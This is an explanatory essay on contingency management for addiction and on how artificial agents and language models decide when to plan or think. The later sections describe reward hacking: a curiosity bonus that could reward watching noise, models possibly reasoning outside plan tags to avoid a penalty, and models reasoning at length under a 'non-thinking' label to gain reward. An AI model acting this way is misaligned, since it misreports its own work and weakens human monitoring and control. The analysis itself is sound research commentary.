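In the voucher version, each clean urine sample earns points that the patient can exchange for goods. In an influential cocaine trial by Higgins and colleagues, the first clean sample was worth $2.50, and the value rose with each further one, reaching $16.25 by the end of the first month. These figures fit three tests a week and increases of $1.25. In many programmes, a positive test resets the voucher to a lower value.

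In the prize version, each clean sample earns a draw from a bowl. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) gives typical odds of 68% for a prize worth about $1, 0.4% for one worth about $100, and less than 7% in total for anything worth more than a dollar. The other prizes are worth about $5 and $20, so a draw is worth between $1.40 and $2.40 on average.

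These sums are small but have a good record. No medication exists for addiction to cocaine or methamphetamine, according to *There's an effective way to treat drug addiction* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. The article describes a Stanford analysis of 157 trials of cocaine treatments, including psychotherapies and drugs, in which contingency management was the one notable success and more than doubled the odds of a negative test. The US Department of Veterans Affairs now offers contingency management at more than 110 medical centres, where patients receive about $200 in coupons over 12 weeks.

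### Are the payments too small to work?

The usual explanation is alternative reinforcement theory. It treats a drug like any other purchase. A patient who takes cocaine forfeits the voucher, so the voucher raises the price of cocaine, and people buy less of something when its price rises. How much less depends on the demand curve, which relates the amount consumed, Q, to the price, C. Regier and Redish use a standard form:

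Q = L × C^b × e^(−aC)

L sets the overall level of consumption, and a and b set the shape of the curve. At price C, the elasticity, which is the percentage change in consumption for a 1% rise in price, is b − aC. At low prices it lies between 0 and −1, so consumption falls more slowly than the price rises. Above a price of (b + 1)/a, the elasticity is below −1 and consumption drops quickly.

Regier and Redish took a demand curve from a study by Bruner and Johnson, who had asked regular cocaine users how much they would buy at various prices. To treat the loss of a voucher as a price increase, they assumed that a person seeking treatment spends $99 on a typical day of use. A unit of cocaine in the study was worth $5 on the street, so $99 buys about 20 units. Losing a $2.50 voucher therefore adds about $0.13 to the price of each unit, and the curve predicts that consumption will fall by 1.6%.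 Losing a $16.25 voucher adds $0.82 per unit, and the predicted fall is 17%.

Finally, they applied the curve to 27 studies from a meta-analysis by Lussier and colleagues. The observed effect was larger than predicted in 21 of them. The median ratio of predicted to observed effect was 0.43, so in a typical study the price change accounted for less than half of the effect.

Regier and Redish acknowledge some weaknesses in this comparison. The demand curve comes from one group of cocaine users, while the trials covered substances from alcohol to stimulants. Many patients received counselling or other treatment alongside the vouchers, and people who seek treatment often have other reasons to stop that the calculation leaves out. The curve also gives a percentage fall in consumption, whereas effect sizes in a meta-analysis are usually standardised differences between groups, and the article doesn't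 explain how to convert one into the other.

The calculation also understates the loss, because it counts only the voucher lost on the day. Suppose a patient's next voucher is worth $16.25, and one positive test sends the value back to $2.50. If she uses cocaine, she loses the $16.25, and then gets $15 less than she would have at each of the next eleven tests, another $165. Her total loss is $181.25, about eleven times the figure in the calculation. Some programmes restore the old value after a run of clean tests, which reduces the loss, but it is still well above a single voucher.

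That could account for a good deal of the gap, if patients look that far ahead. Regier and Redish question whether they do, because people who use drugs discount delayed rewards steeply. A small voucher due at the end of the week should hardly influence a decision on Monday, let alone vouchers due next month. People also tend to reverse their preferences as a temptation gets closer. A patient may sincerely prefer the voucher when both it and the drug are days away, then choose the drug when it is in front of her.

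### From "take it or not" to "which one"

Regier and Redish propose that a voucher prompts the patient to deliberate. When the only question is whether to take the drug, she can decide by habit, but a voucher gives her two concrete options to compare, so she has to imagine what each would bring. They also propose that she values the drug less when she deliberates than when she acts from habit.

Their evidence comes mainly from animals. Rats work much harder for cocaine than for saccharin when each successive reward requires twice as many lever presses, but the same rats choose saccharin when both levers are available. The size of the alternative needed to reduce drug-taking also depends on whether animals can choose directly between the rewards. In one monkey experiment that offered the rewards in separate situations, what the animals gave up by choosing the drug had to increase between 100-fold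 and 1,000-fold before they took much less. Much smaller alternatives were enough when animals chose between two levers.

Timing also supports the proposal. The patient receives the voucher at the clinic long after turning down the drug, which is too late for a habit system that learns from immediate results. If the voucher affects that choice at all, it is presumably because the patient thinks of it at the time. Prizes are a further hint, since they work about as well as vouchers but cost less, and Regier and Redish point out that patients can see them in a cabinet beside the bowl, which makes them easy to imagine.

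The inference is still weak. A price calculation that predicts too small an effect is missing something, but not necessarily a change of mode. Prizes may work because people enjoy a small chance of $100, not because they deliberate more. Giving a rat two levers doesn't guarantee that it deliberates either, since it can compare two stored values. Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019), in *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, even reported that a rat's preference for the non-drug option can itself be a rigid habit. Ahmed had also worked on the saccharin experiments.

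The psychologist Lee Hogarth argues in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020) that most people with addictions choose drugs deliberately rather than out of habit, because they expect a great deal from them, especially when they feel low. He points out that dependent users often adjust their choices in devaluation tests, and that more dependent users value the drug more highly when they can choose something else. If he is right, vouchers give people who are already weighing their options a better reason to abstain, without having to move them from habit to deliberation.

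Redish accepts part of this. In his 2021 chapter, he writes that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not following a well-practised routine, and that a teenager who smokes because he thinks it looks cool is planning with a false belief. He regards addiction as a symptom, and a strong habit as only one of several possible causes. The laboratory evidence is also divided. David, Béracochéa and Walton (2018), in *Memory Systems of the Addicted Brain*, cite work in which repeated exposure to cocaine seemed to promote goal-directed behaviour, and other work in which rodents that gave themselves opiates came to rely entirely on the brain system for habits. The experiment in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* compared 72 people dependent on cocaine with 53 controls. Long training for rewards left the cocaine users insensitive to the consequences of their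 actions, though the task involved points rather than drugs.

Researchers could measure the mode directly by giving patients a two-step or devaluation task before and during treatment and checking whether deliberation increases when the vouchers start. Regier and Redish predict that patients with a healthy prefrontal cortex will benefit most, and they suggest training working memory or putting a picture of the prize on the patient's phone. When Redish returned to the subject in 2021, nobody had yet tested whether these changes improve the treatment. Testing the prediction about the prefrontal cortex would do little to distinguish their account from Hogarth's, because Hogarth could make the same prediction. People who deliberate well should respond better to an incentive, whether or not the incentive made them deliberate.

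### Passing the test without abstaining

Patients earn vouchers for clean urine samples, but they can produce one without giving up the drug. They can bring someone else's urine, dilute their own by drinking a lot of water, or add a chemical that spoils the test. To catch this, programmes watch patients give the sample, check that it is at body temperature, and measure creatinine, a waste product that is less concentrated in diluted urine.

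Patients can get around these checks by timing their drug use. If a test detects use over the previous two days, a patient with appointments on Monday, Wednesday and Friday can take the drug on Friday evening and give a clean, untampered sample on Monday. Testing on unpredictable days makes this riskier, and counting a missed appointment as a positive test means that patients can't avoid a positive result by staying away. A patient may also switch to a substance that the programme doesn't test for and still earn the full reward for abstaining from the first one.

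Smoking is harder to monitor. The BASIS's *How paying people to quit smoking can work* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which 83 smokers experiencing homelessness could attend up to 25 visits, where they reported whether they had smoked in the past seven days and took a carbon monoxide test. Carbon monoxide mostly leaves the body within about a day, so the test can detect smoking from that morning but can't confirm that someone abstained on the other six days.

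These checks take money and staff time. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, a Canadian trial, rewarded patients for attending treatment instead of for abstinence. Attendance is easy to verify remotely, but a patient can collect the reward while using as much as before, so the payment helps only if the treatment works.

Results that rest on clean tests need some caution for the same reasons. The Los Angeles Times article reports that 75% to 95% of tests in California's programme were negative for stimulants over 24 weeks, but that share leaves out patients who dropped out, who are probably the most likely to be using. The same article also reports a difference in deaths, which would be hard to explain by cheating on urine tests. Veterans who received contingency management were 41% less likely to die within a year than a matched group who did not. NEJM Clinician reports that each group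 had 1,481 patients. The study was observational, so the patients who started the programme may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed, such as how much they wanted to stop.

### When the vouchers stop

A patient whose vouchers end still has access to the drug and may relapse through what animal researchers call resurgence, the return of an earlier learned behavior when the reward for its replacement stops. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then stop rewarding lever presses and reward a different response, and the rat switches to it. When they stop rewarding that response too, the rat goes back to pressing the lever, even though it still produces no food. Resurgence also occurs in rats whose original reward was cocaine.

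In *Resurgence as Choice*, Timothy Shahan and Andrew Craig (2017) explain resurgence by how the animal values each response, without supposing that the old habit revives. The animal averages the rewards each response has produced in the past, giving more weight to recent sessions. In the simplest version, a session t sessions ago has a weight of 1/t. Suppose the lever produces 10 pellets a session for four sessions, the new response produces 10 a session for the next four, and then neither produces any.

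| | Value of the lever | Value of the new response | Lever's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last paid session | 2.3 | 7.7 | 23% |
| After one unpaid session | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30% |
| After four unpaid sessions | 1.2 | 2.0 | 38% |

Both values fall over the unrewarded sessions, but the new response loses more because its rewards were recent. The lever's rewards were already old, so a few more sessions make little difference to its value. The lever's share of the animal's choices therefore grows. By the same calculation, rewarding the new response for eight sessions instead of four would cut the lever's share after the first unrewarded session from 30% to 16%.

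Unlike the rat's lever in this experiment, which no longer delivers a reward, a drug still has its old effect whenever a patient returns to it. She could therefore relapse after her vouchers end simply because the drug is once again the most rewarding option available, and a single lapse would renew its value to her. Relapse is also a concern if habits come from repetition, because twelve weeks of refusing a drug is little practice compared with years of taking it.

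The trials are less discouraging than this theory suggests, but their results conflict. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates* describes a randomised trial with 70 people experiencing homelessness. Those who received incentives stayed off cigarettes for longer, but six months after the programme their abstinence rate was similar to the comparison group's. *Vaping cessation interventions* summarises a 2024 trial with 320 low-income smokers, in which adding incentives to counselling and medication made no significant difference at 26 weeks. It also cites a Cochrane analysis of 33 studies with about 21,600 participants, which found with high certainty that incentives improve smoking cessation at long-term follow-up.

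For other drugs, the Center for Health Care Strategies summarises a meta-analysis of 23 randomised studies in which the benefit of vouchers and prizes continued after the payments ended. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a recent meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy.

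These findings are compatible if the lasting benefit is real but modest, since a trial with 70 or 320 people can easily miss an effect that is clear among 21,600. Many patients would then relapse once the payments ended, but enough would stay abstinent to raise the average. Regier and Redish suggest that some might manage this because discounting and other mental abilities that drug use impairs tend to recover during abstinence, so a few paid months may leave a patient better able to decide for herself.

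Clinicians can also try to replace the voucher, before it runs out, with rewards that don't end on a date set by the clinic. In the community reinforcement approach, therapists help patients find such rewards in family, work and hobbies. Flanagan and colleagues describe programmes that begin with payments and move on to these. The Los Angeles Times article cites a review of 50 studies of people addicted to stimulants, in which adding community reinforcement to rewards for abstinence cut cocaine-positive tests by more than a third compared with those rewards alone.

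## Artificial agents that decide when to plan

Engineers can write the rule that divides an agent's control between habit and planning, whereas psychologists have to infer the brain's rule from people's choices. Some engineers have built gates that depend on how accurate the agent's predictions have been. Others have penalized planning and let the agent learn when it is worth the penalty.

### Gates that follow prediction errors

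Many of these gates draw on theories of the brain. For example, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain gives control to whichever system, habit or planning, is more certain. If the habit system estimates an action's value at between 4 and 10, and the planning system estimates it at between 5 and 7, planning takes control because its range is narrower.

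In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed a rule based on reliability, meaning how accurate each system's recent predictions have been. The habit system predicts rewards, so its mistakes are reward prediction errors. The planning system predicts the next state, so its mistakes are state prediction errors. For example, if a planner's model gives a spaceship a 70% chance of flying to the red planet, as in the two-step task, landing on red produces a state prediction error of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and landing on purple produces an error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. On this account, the brain mixes the two systems' values, giving more weight to the system with the smaller recent errors. It also leans towards habit because habit takes less effort. Brain imaging offers some support. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* replicated earlier signs that activity in the inferior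 lateral prefrontal cortex follows the reliability of both systems, most closely that of whichever is more reliable at the time.

A planner can have low uncertainty about values and still score as unreliable. If the ship really does fly to red 70% of the time, the planner's model is perfect, but its average error is still 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, because the flights are partly random. A gate based on state prediction errors will give this planner less weight. A gate based on uncertainty need not do so, since a planner that knows the odds and each planet's value can calculate the ship's average value exactly.

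In *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, Fard and Trappenberg (2017) built a simple gate for a simulated two-joint robot arm. The habit system is a model-free learner, and the planner is a network that has learned which joint movements bring the arm from one position to another. Habit always makes the first two moves of an attempt. After that, habit keeps control as long as its last reward prediction error was below 1, and otherwise the planner moves the arm. They report that the agent came to rely on habit once it had learned the reward, and that it coped when they changed the reward or the arm's mechanics.

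An outcome much worse than predicted produces a large negative error, which is also below the threshold of 1, so the rule as written would leave habit in control just when its predictions had failed badly. The researchers may have meant to use the error's absolute value.

### The Curious Meta-Controller

Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2019) object in *Curious Meta-Controller* that Fard and Trappenberg's gate needs a threshold chosen in advance and doesn't account for the quality of the planner's model. Their own gate depends on whether the model is improving.

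Their robot sees its surroundings through a camera. One network compresses each image into 32 numbers, and a model uses these numbers and the robot's action to predict the next 32 numbers and the next reward. Call the model's average error over the last 40 steps E. The learning progress at step t is the average error 20 steps earlier minus the average error now:

LP(t) = E(t − 20) − E(t)

If learning progress was zero or positive at the last step, the planner chooses the next action. If it was negative, the habit system does. For example, if the average error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 over 20 steps, learning progress is 0.2 and the robot plans. To plan, it takes the next three actions that the habit system would choose, simulates them with the model, and adjusts them ten times to bring the predicted reward closer to a target. It carries out only the first action and then starts again.

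Hafez and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, one in which a robot arm reaches for an object and one in which a child-sized humanoid grasps a glass. They added the controller to two model-free learning methods, DDPG and CACLA, and trained each combination for 10,000 attempts, repeating the training from five random starting points. The table shows the average reward near the end of training in the harder version of each task, where the reward is 1 for success, -1 for toppling the glass, and 0 otherwise.

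| Task | DDPG alone | DDPG with the controller | CACLA alone | CACLA with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | No improvement | 0.69 | Below 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Grasping | No improvement | 0.22 | Below 0 | 0.81 |

These are large gains, but the controller adds a planner, a gate and a curiosity bonus at once, so it is hard to say how much the gate contributed. A robot that always planned, or one that switched at random, would have been a useful comparison.

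Hafez, Weber and colleagues improved the gate a year later in *Improving robot dual-system motor learning with intrinsically motivated meta-control* (2020). A model may be improving in one situation and useless in another, so they divided the compressed images into regions and gave each region its own model and its own measure of learning progress. The planner now looks up to six steps ahead but stops early if the simulation enters a region where learning progress is negative. With DDPG, the new controller earned 0.62 in the harder grasping task and the old one 0.24. On the physical robot, the new controller grasped the object in 76% of 25 trials, compared with 44% for the old one.

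*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) returns to the reliability rule, mixing model-free and model-based values according to each system's recent prediction errors. It then adds a third, Pavlovian value, which is a learned attraction or aversion to a cue, such as a dog's response to a bell that has come before food. This value has to differ between actions, because adding the same amount to every action would not change the choice.

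Guidi and colleagues simulated four drones searching a grid of 24 by 36 cells for a radio transmitter. Cues attract the drones to gates with a clear line of sight to the transmitter and repel them from areas without GPS. Over 60 runs, drones with cues learned faster than drones without them, and drones with both cues and planning did best. However, the four conditions only switch cues or planning on or off. None replaces the arbitration gate with a fixed mixture, so the experiment provides little evidence about arbitration. The cues also add a new reward that drones might game. A drone earns 5 points for entering a gate area, and unless only the first entry counts, it could collect them repeatedly by going in and out. The final routes in the paper are fairly direct, so these drones apparently didn't do this.

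### When curiosity rewards noise

None of these gates is itself a reward for switching, but an agent could still gain reward by influencing one if part of its reward depends on the same measurement. The Curious Meta-Controller meets this condition because it uses learning progress both to choose the mode and to calculate a bonus.

Designers add curiosity bonuses to encourage an agent to explore when rewards are rare. The simplest kind rewards the agent for its model's prediction errors, because a large error suggests there is something to learn. But some errors never shrink. If a robot watches a television showing random static, its model can't learn to predict the next image, so the robot keeps earning the full bonus. This is reward gaming, since the measured curiosity is high while the robot learns nothing. Hafez and colleagues also point out that prediction-error bonuses draw an agent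 to regions that are unpredictable by nature.

The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, so that the agent earns a bonus only while its errors are falling. The agent then earns nothing for watching static, because its error stays high. But if the designer counts improvements and ignores setbacks, an agent could let its model forget something and earn another bonus for relearning it.

Hafez and colleagues also base their bonus on learning progress, and argue that this makes it robust to noise. Yet they define it as *minus* the learning progress:

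total reward = task reward − LP(t) / (1 + 0.1t)

The robot therefore gets a bonus when its model's errors rise and a penalty when they fall. Their 2020 paper states this openly and explains that the aim is to collect data where the model is still poor, so that training can improve it.

That aim is reasonable, but the bonus would reward the robot for finding the television. Suppose the average error is 0.1 elsewhere in the room and 1 in front of the screen. As the robot turns to the screen and keeps watching, its average error rises by 0.9. Each bonus compares the present average with the one 20 steps earlier, so the bonuses add up to 20 × 0.9 = 18 before any fading or rescaling. They then stop, and looking away would subtract the same 18. Without fading, turning to the screen and then away produces no net gain, but a robot that is still watching when the attempt ends keeps its gain for that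 attempt. With fading, even a robot that looks away can come out ahead, because the bonus has more weight during the early gain than during the later loss. In the published algorithm, t restarts with every attempt, so the bonus returns to nearly full strength each time.

The gate makes matters worse. The bonus is positive exactly when learning progress is negative, which is also when the gate selects habit for the next step. Hafez and colleagues meant the bonus to reward curiosity, but it is effectively a switch reward for not planning. Once the robot has settled in front of the screen, learning progress hovers around zero. Because the gate checks whether the model's error is falling, not whether it is low, it will often select the planner even though the model's predictions of the static are worthless.

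The experiments show no sign of this. The model's average error fell steadily, and the 2020 robot planned more as training went on. But neither task contained anything like a television. The 2019 paper doesn't test the claim about noise, and the 2020 paper leaves environments with random dynamics to future work.

### Thinking only when it is worth the cost

A prediction-error gate can select the planner when planning would change nothing. If habit and planning would choose the same action, the effort is wasted however reliable the planner is. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this around 1990 with the value of computation, which treats thinking as an action with its own benefit and cost:

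value of computation = expected value of the action chosen after thinking − expected value of the action chosen now − cost of thinking

The agent should think only if the result is positive. Suppose it expects route A to be worth 10 and route B to be worth 8. Looking at a map would reveal, with a probability of 20%, that B is actually worth 15, and otherwise that it is worth 6.25. The agent would switch to B in the first case and gain 5, and would keep to A in the other. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the map is worth consulting if that costs less than 1. If the best possible news about B were that it is worth 9.5, the agent would take A in any case, and the map would be worth nothing. (Kool and colleagues' account of why people plan more at higher stakes has the same form.)

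Working out the exact value of a computation can take longer than the computation itself. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as assuming that the agent will act immediately after one more step of thinking. Another approach penalizes the agent for thinking during training and lets it learn from experience when thinking is worth the penalty.

### A language model that plans in Crafter

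Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, take this route with a language model that plays Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to unlock 22 achievements, the hardest of which is collecting a diamond. The model receives a text description of its surroundings. At each step it can reply with just an action, or write a plan between two tags and then give the action. The plan stays in the model's input on later steps until the model writes a new one.

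They define the planning advantage as the average difference a new plan would make to future reward:

planning advantage = E[ V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan) ]

Here c is the model's input, including recent observations and actions, V is the expected reward from there on, and E is the average over the plans the model might write. The model should plan when this advantage exceeds the cost of planning, which has three parts. The first is the tokens in the plan, and the second is the time it takes, which counts as zero here because the game waits. The third is instability, the harm from changing plans too often. Paglieri and colleagues represent it as a constant times the frequency of planning times (1 − the average quality of the plans), so frequent planning hurts most when the plans are poor.

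In Russell and Wefald's scheme, an ideal agent can always keep its original choice, so thinking can't be expected to make things worse, apart from the time and computation it uses. But Crafter's planner replaces the old plan with the new one even if the new one is worse, so the planning advantage can be negative.

The training objective subtracts only the token cost, since instability already lowers the score in the game:

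maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( task reward − d × k × plan length ) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the game, d is 1 on steps where the model writes a plan and 0 otherwise, and k is the penalty per token.

Before training anything, the researchers tested how often a model should plan by having Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter 100 times on each of several fixed planning schedules. It scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step took about 38,800 tokens, more than three times as many as planning every four steps, and scored barely higher than never planning.

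They found a similar pattern in a game of their own in which the player searches a network of nodes but sees only those nearby. A model that planned at every step backtracked most often, apparently because it kept changing its plan. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on this game when it never planned, or planned about once at the start, than when it planned more often, perhaps because the game was too easy to require a plan. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work, since they tended to plan always or never.

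Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. They first had the 70-billion-parameter model play 1,024 games, planning at intervals of 2 to 12 steps and following 16 different planning instructions. One version of the smaller model learned to imitate these games with the plans included, and another learned from the same actions without the plans. They then used reinforcement learning to improve each version's play. For comparison, they also applied reinforcement learning to the smaller model without the imitation stage.

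| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Planning | Score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Imitation only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Both stages | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

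Imitating plans helped even before reinforcement learning, perhaps because a plan explains the actions that follow. Without the imitation stage, letting the agent plan freely hurt its performance. The fully trained planner scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the much larger model on its best schedule, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The difference in score is small, so the reduction in tokens is more impressive.

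The planner still had a lot of room to improve. According to GPT-5 mini, another language model that the researchers used as a judge, the planner completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% after imitation alone. It dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, up from 35%.

Reinforcement learning also made it easier for people to direct the model. A person can write a plan and insert it in place of the model's own. The model didn't follow such plans reliably after imitation alone, but after reinforcement learning it followed them well enough to collect a diamond, which no model managed on its own. The evidence is mainly examples, and the successful game came after about 20 attempts.

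### Was the planner paying for its plans?

In the main runs, the model learned from the game score alone to plan less often and more briefly, without the per-token penalty that the objective implies. Paglieri and colleagues initially penalised frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions, but they removed these penalties because the models often stopped planning altogether (mode collapse).

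The model could all but stop planning even when the reward included no deduction for it. Reinforcement learning in these runs penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting version. When the researchers tested different strengths of this penalty, values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well, but with a weak penalty of 0.05 the model planned once at the start and never again. The settings for the main runs also list 0.05, yet planning survived there. The test left out the usual gradual increase in the learning rate, which may explain the difference.

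In separate runs, Paglieri and colleagues did penalize plans, by 0.001 or 0.005 points per token. If an achievement earns 1 point, as in the standard game, a 60-token plan loses 0.06 points at the lower rate and 0.3 at the higher. The models wrote fewer and shorter plans, and their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model has absorbed the planning into its network and no longer needs to write it down. Alternatively, the plans may no longer have helped much by then.

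A less welcome explanation is that the model could reason outside the plan tags, where the penalty for planning doesn't apply. If it wrote "the skeleton is close, so I should block the tunnel first" there, the text could still guide the action that followed. The response would then be mislabelled, because it would contain planning but be counted as plain action.

A few features of the set-up make this harder. The instructions allow only an optional plan and a single action, and a reply can't exceed 200 tokens. The program that reads the reply might also fail to recognise an action surrounded by other text, which could waste the turn. But none of these features directly penalises the extra text, and a model trained to use fewer plan tokens might learn a format that the program accepts.

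Paglieri and colleagues report no case of reasoning outside the tags. The closest thing in the paper is that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes confused the plan tags with the tags it normally uses for its own reasoning. The researchers hadn't trained it on any reward for planning less, so this wasn't gaming. But their comparison of runs with and without a penalty for planning covers scores, how often the models planned and how long the plans were, which would all look the same if some reasoning had moved outside the tags. Counting every token in the reply would show whether this happened, and penalizing every token except the action would remove the incentive to move reasoning there.

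That penalty would not apply to planning inside the network. This is fine if the purpose is to save computation, because the model runs the same network for each token whether or not it plans internally. But it is a problem if people want to read the plans or replace them with their own. Paglieri and colleagues regard written plans as essential for this, so a penalty that moves planning out of the text could save tokens but reduce human control.

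## Language models rewarded for answering without thinking

A language model that thinks before every answer uses a lot of computation on questions that need very little. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solving a grade-school problem. The model had to work out how far apart two cars are two hours after one going 70 miles an hour passes one going 60. It wrote more than 2,600 tokens before answering 20 miles, partly because it failed to determine which car was in front.

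Zhang and colleagues tested where thinking helps by having the model answer 500 competition problems 16 times with thinking and 16 times without. The problems were graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Up to level 3, answers without thinking were much shorter and about as accurate as answers with it, and on level 1 they were slightly more accurate.

Developers at first let users choose whether a model should think before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3 came out in 2025 with a thinking mode that users can turn on or off (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning When to Think*). Mainstream models that read images as well as text still rely on people to choose, according to *AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Users then have to guess how hard a question is before seeing an answer.

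A developer can instead use a router, a separate model that judges each question and passes it to a thinking or a non-thinking model. But Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) point out in *Thinkless* that routers have little information about what those models can do. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American high-school competition, one router sent only 47% of questions to the thinking model. With this router, 17% of answers were right, compared with 28% when the thinking model answered every question. Asking the model to choose doesn't work well either. Tu and colleagues instructed a model to decide whether to think based on a question's difficulty, and saw no real sign that it did so.

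### Three ways to pay for a direct answer

Three methods published in May 2025 use rewards to train language models to choose whether to think before answering: AdaptThink (Zhang and colleagues), AutoThink (Tu and colleagues) and Thinkless (Fang and colleagues). In all three, a correct answer earns a higher reward in non-thinking mode, and the training program identifies the mode from the first token of the answer.

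A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning between two markers, then a solution for the user. In AdaptThink and AutoThink, an answer counts as non-thinking if the model's first token is the closing marker, which leaves the reasoning section empty. Thinkless instead adds two special tokens, one for short answers and one for thinking, and the model begins its response with one of them.

| Method | Thinking, right | Thinking, wrong | Non-thinking, right | Non-thinking, wrong |
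|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| AdaptThink | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Thinkless | 1 − c | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, c is a deduction between 0 and 1. AdaptThink also subtracts the original model's accuracy on the question, but this is the same for every answer to that question, so it doesn't favour either mode.

AdaptThink's bonus comes from a constraint. Zhang and colleagues wanted as many non-thinking answers as possible without accuracy falling below that of the original model. They turned the constraint into a term with weight λ:

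maximise E[ N + λ (R − R₀) ]

Here N is 1 for a non-thinking answer and 0 otherwise, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R₀ is the original model's accuracy. Dividing by λ and writing δ for 1/λ gives

maximise E[ δN + R − R₀ ]

so δ is a bonus for the non-thinking label, whether or not the answer is right. With δ at 0.05, if thinking is right 90% of the time on some question, training favours a direct answer only if it would be right more than 85% of the time.

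Fixing the bonus δ in advance turns the constraint on accuracy into a trade-off, so accuracy can fall below its original level. With δ at 0.1, a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, down from 29.4% before training. With no bonus, it still answered 70% of grade-school problems without thinking, and its accuracy improved more than with any bonus. Unlike the original GRPO, AdaptThink doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so a small bonus stays small.

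A model that always thinks gives no non-thinking answers to learn from, so AdaptThink starts half of the training answers in thinking mode and half in non-thinking mode. Tu and colleagues found that adding an ellipsis after the opening thinking marker was enough to make the model sometimes skip thinking, though no more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Fang and colleagues first train the model on examples of both styles. They also weight the first token separately in training, because it would otherwise be one token among thousands. Without the separate weight, the model soon stopped thinking almost entirely (mode collapse).

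The reported results for all three methods were good. AdaptThink cut the average length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 53% and raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. AutoThink cut tokens by 52% on its own set of benchmarks and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 51.7%. Thinkless used thinking on only 26% of a set of algebra problems, and accuracy fell by about one point.

### When a false label pays

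A model can begin with the non-thinking token and then reason at length anyway. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward hacking, and AutoThink's basic rewards show why a model gains reward by mislabelling its responses this way.

Suppose that thinking gives the right answer with probability q. If the model thinks and labels its answer honestly, it earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, so it expects q. If it does the same thinking under the non-thinking label, it expects

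2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which is more than q whenever q exceeds one half. Take a question that the model gets right 90% of the time with thinking and 70% of the time without. Honest thinking earns 0.9 on average and a direct answer earns 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1, so an honest model would answer directly, as the designers intended. But a mislabelled response earns 1.7, more than either.

The first of AutoThink's three training stages makes the false label even more rewarding. To keep both modes in use, it lowers the rewards for whichever mode makes up more than half of a training batch. If 75% of the answers are labelled as thinking, a thinking answer earns 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, while a non-thinking one still earns 2 or −1. Correctly labelled thinking then has an expected reward of q − 0.5, and the false label gives a higher one whenever q is above one quarter. In AdaptThink the false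 label always raises the expected reward, though only by 0.05, and in Thinkless it raises it by c × q.

A model might learn to reason under the non-thinking label even if the label earned no bonus. Once the model has written the first token, it earns more if the rest of the answer is right, and reasoning helps to make it right. Gan and colleagues tested a version of AdaptThink trained with no bonus, and its non-thinking answers averaged 3,246 tokens over five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 2,281 for the version with the usual bonus. The comparison is rough because the two versions skipped thinking on different questions, but removing the bonus clearly didn't make the label reliable.

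### Thinking after the end of thinking

The model from AutoThink's first stage shows the problem most clearly. Gan and colleagues found that its "non-thinking" answers on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking answers. Hard problems need some written working in any mode, but the non-thinking answers were nearly twice as long as those of the untrained model, which averaged 5,793 tokens when Tu and colleagues made it skip thinking on the same problems.

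Gan and colleagues also print an example from an AutoThink model. The question asks how many minutes a woman named Aya spends on her nine-kilometre morning walk, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model's first token closes the reasoning section, so the answer counts as non-thinking. The model then reasons at length, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and closes the reasoning section a second time before giving the correct answer, 204. The training rule would give this response a reward of 2, but only 1 if the same reasoning were labelled as thinking.

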